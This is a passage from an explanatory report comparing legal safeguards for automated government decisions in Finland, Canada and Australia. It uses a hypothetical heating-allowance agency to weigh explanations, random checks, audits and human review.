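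A proven explanation can mislead as well, because proving that someone calculated LIME's approximation correctly does not make the approximation more accurate. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that an organisation could train a biased model from the start to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing this would require a further proof of how the organisation trained the model.

These methods therefore protect people against an agency that secretly changes its rule or makes exceptions, but not against one that applies a bad rule consistently, which was the problem in Robodebt. To detect a bad rule, someone has to read it and compare it with the legislation. An independent auditor must do this if the public is not allowed to.

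### When one safeguard becomes an excuse

An agency with several safeguards can use one as a reason for neglecting another. The German ministry cited closed court proceedings when it proposed secrecy. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state argued that it had assessed the effects on privacy when drafting the legislation and did not need to do so again for each project. It also argued that the participating bodies' separate reviews amounted to a full review. The Hague District Court disagreed, because each body could judge only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body examined the combination.

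Limited budgets can force agencies to choose between safeguards. Suppose that the heating-allowance agency has 3,000 hours a year, enough for 1,500 random checks, and moves 2,000 of them to an independent audit with a 60 per cent chance of finding the mistaken rule. The remaining 500 checks have only a 33 per cent chance of finding it, but the checks and audit together have a 73 per cent chance, slightly above the 70 per cent chance with 1,500 checks alone. However, the margin of error for the overall error rate grows from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, and the sample contains about 5 wrongful approvals instead of 15. The choice is defensible if the agency says openly that it will know less about its overall error rate and wrongful approvals.

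A tight budget can justify fewer random checks, because they take up officials' time, but it does not justify vague decision letters or a secret manual. A rule-based program has to test every condition anyway, so listing any that were not met in the letter costs almost nothing per case. The agency also needs an up-to-date manual for its own staff, whether or not the public can read it.

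## Which combinations are in use, and how have they done?

Finland's general legislation on fully automated decisions, in force since 2023, excludes learned models, gives most people who receive an adverse decision a right to human review, and requires agencies to document and publish what they automate. Finnish Customs automates about 98 per cent of its decisions under these rules. Nearly all of them are approvals, so Customs relies more on checks than on explanations. Canada requires more scrutiny of systems that can do more harm. Australia has no general legislation more than ten years after Robodebt began, but a new privacy duty starts on 10 December 2026, and a member of parliament introduced a bill in September. We know far more about what these rules require than about whether they have reduced wrong decisions.

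### When Finnish law allows automation

Finnish agencies were automating decisions before any general legislation covered the practice. The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who supervise the authorities, found that the automated procedures of the tax administration and the benefits agency Kela lacked the necessary legal basis, according to a parliamentary committee's report on the reform. Parliament then added a chapter to each of two acts, effective 1 May 2023, and agencies that already used automation had 18 months to comply.

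Chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003) sets the conditions for automation. Under section 53e, software may decide a matter only if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. For example, if the Heating Allowance Act also provided a supplement for "exceptional hardship", the program could not decide who suffers such hardship, but an official could assess it and record the answer. The program could then calculate the amount and issue the decision.

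This condition is less strict than it sounds, because an established practice can satisfy it. The KEHA Centre (2024), a Finnish agency that automates statements on unemployment benefits, cites the government's explanation of section 53e. Under that explanation, a matter qualifies if the result follows clearly from the law and the facts, or if the law leaves much room for interpretation but the authority has an established practice of deciding that type of case the same way. An established practice can be wrong. If officials at the heating-allowance agency had for years refused tenants who had no separate heating bill, the agency could have regarded this as established practice and programmed it. The refusals would still be unlawful, because section 53e also requires decisions to follow the applicable law, but nobody inside the agency would have a reason to doubt them.

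The program must also follow "processing rules". The Information Management Act, as amended in Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), defines these as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to control automated processing. A model that learns its rules from data does not fit this definition. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, also describes the reform as limited to rule-based automation. Finnish Customs, the KEHA Centre and the transport and communications agency Traficom all say they do not use learning AI for automated decisions. According to the government's explanation, processing rules also determine which cases are moved from the automated procedure to an official, so learned models seem to be excluded even if they only sort cases.

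The exclusion does not apply when an official approves the result. At the PRH, software drafts some decisions, which an officer then verifies and finalises, and the Act does not count these as automated. Chapter 8b would therefore not stop an agency from using a learned model to draft refusals. If the officer approved every draft with a click, the applicant would have neither the chapter's protection nor real human judgement.

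### Human review and notice

Section 53f makes human review a precondition for automation. A person who receives an automated decision must be able to request a correction of any part of it, free of charge, from the authority that made it or from another under the same data controller. An official, not software, must decide the request. The guarantee does not apply when the authority approves a claim that concerns nobody else. It covers only natural persons, so companies must rely on any review that other legislation offers.

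Other acts can change the details. Since January 2024, the Customs Act has allowed software to approve some requests for review, for example when the customer presents new evidence, but only an official can refuse one. The KEHA Centre issues statements to Kela or an unemployment fund on whether a jobseeker meets certain conditions for benefits. A jobseeker cannot appeal against the statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it or appeal against the benefit decision that relies on it. That appeal goes to a special board and then to the Insurance Court, so getting a correction this way may take much longer.

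Under section 53g, the decision must state that the authority made it automatically and where to find the document authorising the automation. The ordinary duty to give reasons also applies. For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which processing rules produced it and at which stages a person took part. This record makes a causal explanation possible, though Finnish law does not add a duty to send one to each person. The heating-allowance agency would need such a record for every refused tenant, and could use it to list in the letter the conditions the tenant did not meet.

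### Duties before and after launch

Chapter 6a of the Information Management Act sets out what the agency must do at each stage:

| Stage | Duty | In the heating-allowance example |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, and have someone check and approve them | A lawyer compares the heating-bill condition with section 3 |
| Before launch and at every change | Check that the procedure matches this documentation | Testers confirm what the program does with an empty field |
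| Before launch | Issue an implementation decision and publish it online | The website explains why the agency may automate the allowance |
| During use | Monitor whether decisions are correct, and keep the data accurate and up to date | Staff look for outdated register entries |
| When an error appears | Act without delay, and record the error, its effects and the correction | Staff look for other tenants with the same refusal |

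The first duty gives the agency its best chance of preventing the 400 wrongful refusals. The documentation must also cover how the program avoids discrimination, how it establishes the facts and hears the applicant, and how it gives reasons or why it may omit them. The agency must record who approved each document, and the approver must check that its content is lawful. In the Australian job-seeker case, policy staff and lawyers each assumed that the other had compared the new wording with the software. That assumption would have been harder to make if there had been a named approver, though an approver who learned the law from the agency's manual may still approve a mistaken rule.

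Section 28c requires the agency to monitor decisions but does not mention random selection, a minimum number of checks or an outside auditor, so the agency decides how thoroughly to check for its own errors. German tax law specifies random checks, but auditors found that officials had not done most of them properly.

The duty to handle errors is more specific. A Finnish authority that discovers an error in the procedure must document its effects, which should lead staff from the first successful tenant to the other 399. This addresses a central weakness of Robodebt, where the department corrected individual debts but kept the method. Chapter 6a does not itself reopen the old refusals, because separate provisions govern the correction of past decisions.

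The agency must name the people responsible for quality assurance, monitoring and errors. Public employees who carry out these duties are subject to the criminal rules on misconduct by civil servants, except for the penalty of dismissal.

### What an implementation decision reveals

In October 2024, the KEHA Centre issued its implementation decision, which is available in English. In it, the agency goes through both acts section by section, explains why it considers its procedure lawful, and names the official who presented the matter and the director who approved it. The agency lists the processing rules among the supporting documents and says it tested the procedure, but the decision includes neither the text of the rules nor the test results.

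Tenants would not learn from a similar document for the heating allowance that the program requires a heating bill, but a tenants' association could use it to identify which documents to request. Many American authorities replied that they had no such records. A Finnish authority cannot properly give that reply, because the law requires it to write the rules down and keep them for at least five years after the procedure ends.

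Nobody can appeal the implementation decision itself, so the association would have to support an individual tenant's case. It could also complain to the authority that supervises the agency, as anyone can under the Administrative Procedure Act. The supervisor may explain what the law requires or issue a warning, and the complainant cannot appeal the outcome. So enforcement depends on reviews of individual decisions and on supervisors who choose to investigate.

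### Finnish Customs

Of the 13.7 million decisions that Finnish Customs made in 2024, only about 300,000 involved an official. Software handles all normal import, export and transit declarations unless there is a reason to select a case for an official. If Customs does not intend to accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. Customs does not automate penalties.

The rule that software only approves has two exceptions. The software can reject a request to cancel an import declaration that Customs has not yet cleared, and it can cancel a declaration if the customer does nothing by the deadline. The customer cannot ask for a review of a cancellation for inactivity but can submit a new declaration. Silence had much harsher consequences in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's software treated it as evidence of fraud.

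When Customs approves a declaration, it accepts it as submitted, so a mistake can still cost the customer money. If someone types €2,000 instead of €200 as the value of a parcel, they pay tax on the higher amount. No official will see the mistake unless Customs selects the declaration for checking, so the customer has to notice it.

Customs uses risk criteria and random checks to send some cases that are suitable for automation to officials instead. Its public description does not give the number of random checks, how thorough they are, or how many errors they find. There appears to be no outside assessment of its automated decisions. The 98 per cent figure measures only how much Customs automates, so the error rate could be very low or high.

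### When software can only approve

Finnish law does not limit automation to approvals. The Legal Register Centre, which keeps registers for the justice system, describes how people can seek review of its automated negative decisions. The heating allowance can illustrate the clear advantages of Customs' approach. If the program could issue only the 160,000 approvals among its 200,000 annual decisions, the other 40,000 applications would go to officials.

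Explanations would then matter less in most cases, because people who get what they asked for have little to contest and need only a short letter with the main facts. The 40,000 applicants at risk of refusal would still need full reasons, but an official who has examined the case could write them.

Suppose these officials prevent half of the 4,000 scattered wrongful refusals by phoning applicants when something looks odd. That would help 2,000 households, compared with the 240 that complaints help at the original rates. The 400 tenants would benefit only if the officials followed section 3 instead of the manual.

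The arrangement does not address the 2,000 wrongful approvals, but the agency can now concentrate its random checks on approvals. A sample of 1,500 would contain about 19 wrongful ones, giving an estimated rate of about 1.25 per cent, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points.

Staff time is the main obstacle. At half an hour each, 40,000 applications take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 officials. Customs can leave refusals to officials because few of its decisions need an official, while a benefit that refuses one applicant in five needs far more staff. Eligible people may also wait longer for an official's decision than for an automated one. An agency with a long queue could shorten it by loosening the conditions for automatic approval, and only random checks would show how many wrongful approvals this caused.

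### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal government ties the safeguards to the possible harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is not an act of parliament but an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. A department fills in a questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels based on how seriously its decisions could affect people and how hard the effects would be to reverse. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but an official must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

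The requirements for explanation and outside expert review also increase with the level, and departments publish the results of their assessments. The directive covers both rule-based systems and learned models, so a learned model could decide low-impact cases alone, which Finnish law rules out. Conversely, a decision to end someone's right to stay in the country might meet the Finnish test if it followed clearly from a date in a register, but its consequences would probably place it at a Canadian level that requires an official.

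Departments assess their own systems, so they have a reason to choose answers that lead to a lower level. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the same incentive in Dutch risk classifications. Publication lets outsiders question the answers. But an impact assessment mainly records what a department expects, so even perfect compliance with this duty would not show how many decisions turned out to be wrong.

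### Australia's plans and its new privacy duty

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, and the government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation with *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) and had received more than 40 submissions by January 2025. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) said it was still developing the framework, and in July its *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed the framework as something to develop.

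Australia's planned framework will be technology-neutral, so unlike the Finnish rules it could allow learned models. The government is also considering, but has not yet committed to, a right to ask for meaningful information about how an agency reached a substantially automated decision. This right would bring Australia closer to the GDPR.

For now, Australian law deals with automation act by act. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects departments preparing provisions for automated decisions to address transparency and safeguards (*Instructor Guidance Note*, 2026). These provisions usually treat the system's decision as that of a particular person, such as the minister or the head of the agency. That person is legally responsible for the decision but has normally never seen the case.

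From 10 December 2026, organisations and agencies covered by the Privacy Act will have a general duty to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what kinds of personal information they use for them. According to the OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty applies to all decisions made from that date, even if the agency set up the program earlier. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the duty also covers partly automated decisions, where a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official approve each result.

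Under this duty, the heating-allowance agency could write that it "uses information about income, address and heating costs to decide applications by computer". The sentence would be accurate, but a tenant could not tell from it that an empty field leads to refusal. The OAIC enforces the duty and published guidance on it in September. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*, another law firm's summary, reports penalties of up to $66,000 for organisations that fail to meet the act's transparency requirements. These penalties concern missing information in a policy, and an agency could comply fully but still make wrong decisions.

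### The aged-care tool

A recent Australian case shows what can happen without general rules. Since November 2025, assessors who visit older people at home have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which places each person at a level of funded support. The assessors could not overrule the tool. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined were placed at a lower level than before.

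A human took part in every case but, like some of the officers in Robodebt, had no authority over the result. Section 53e of the Finnish act would at least have required the department to state whether the classification required individual judgement and, if so, which official had exercised it. Section 53f would have required an official with the power to correct the result.

The department received 834 requests for internal review in the first months. This figure does not give an error rate, because it does not show how many people the tool classified or how many requests succeeded. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it. By September the government had made a change, which independent MP Kate Chaney said applied only to "clearly incorrect" cases.

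A 2026 Australian government bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. These include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Finnish law reserves such judgement for officials, except in settled types of case. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and called for much better safeguards.

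### The bill of September 2026

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a single standard for the whole federal government, with transparency, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, gives more detail. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them meaningfully. The bill would prohibit automating discretionary judgement, with exceptions, and would not itself give any agency new powers to automate.

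The bill goes further than Finnish law in one respect, because it would give the Commonwealth Ombudsman the role of auditing systems, while Finnish agencies mostly examine their own. Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the bill would also create a public register, which the Ombudsman would oversee. The summary does not mention random checks, so wrongful approvals could escape notice unless the Ombudsman sampled them.

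The bill may never become law. OPAX lists five other bills by Chaney. Parliament has removed four from its agenda, and one is still pending. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney acknowledges that automation can decide routine cases faster and more consistently than people. She also reports that more than 80 per cent of the constituents she surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. Their discomfort may help her politically, but it does not show how often the decisions are wrong.

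### What is binding, and what anyone has measured

The table compares the four sets of rules. The last row describes a proposal, and the Canadian row describes duties that government policy imposes on departments.

| Rules | Explanation | Checks on decisions | Examination of the system | Access to information | Main enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's two acts | Ordinary reasons and notice of automation | Quality control, with no fixed random share | By the agency itself | Implementation decision online | Individual reviews, courts and supervisory authorities |
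| Canada's directive | More demanding at higher levels | Monitoring of results | Expert review, depending on the level | Published impact assessment | Treasury Board |
| Australia's privacy duty | None for the individual case | None | None | Kinds of decisions and data in the privacy policy | OAIC |
| Australia's proposed bill | Notice and a meaningful explanation | Human override for high-risk uses | Risk assessment and the Ombudsman's audits | Public register | Ombudsman |

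Finnish agencies have issued the required documents, and figures are available for how many decisions Customs automates, but the evidence does not show whether errors have become rarer since 2023. Australia's privacy duty has not started, so it has no results yet.

The clearest measurement concerns an older Australian duty to publish information about how agencies work. In research released in January 2026, the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy or guidelines on its use. Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system that produced Robodebt, was reportedly among the 23.
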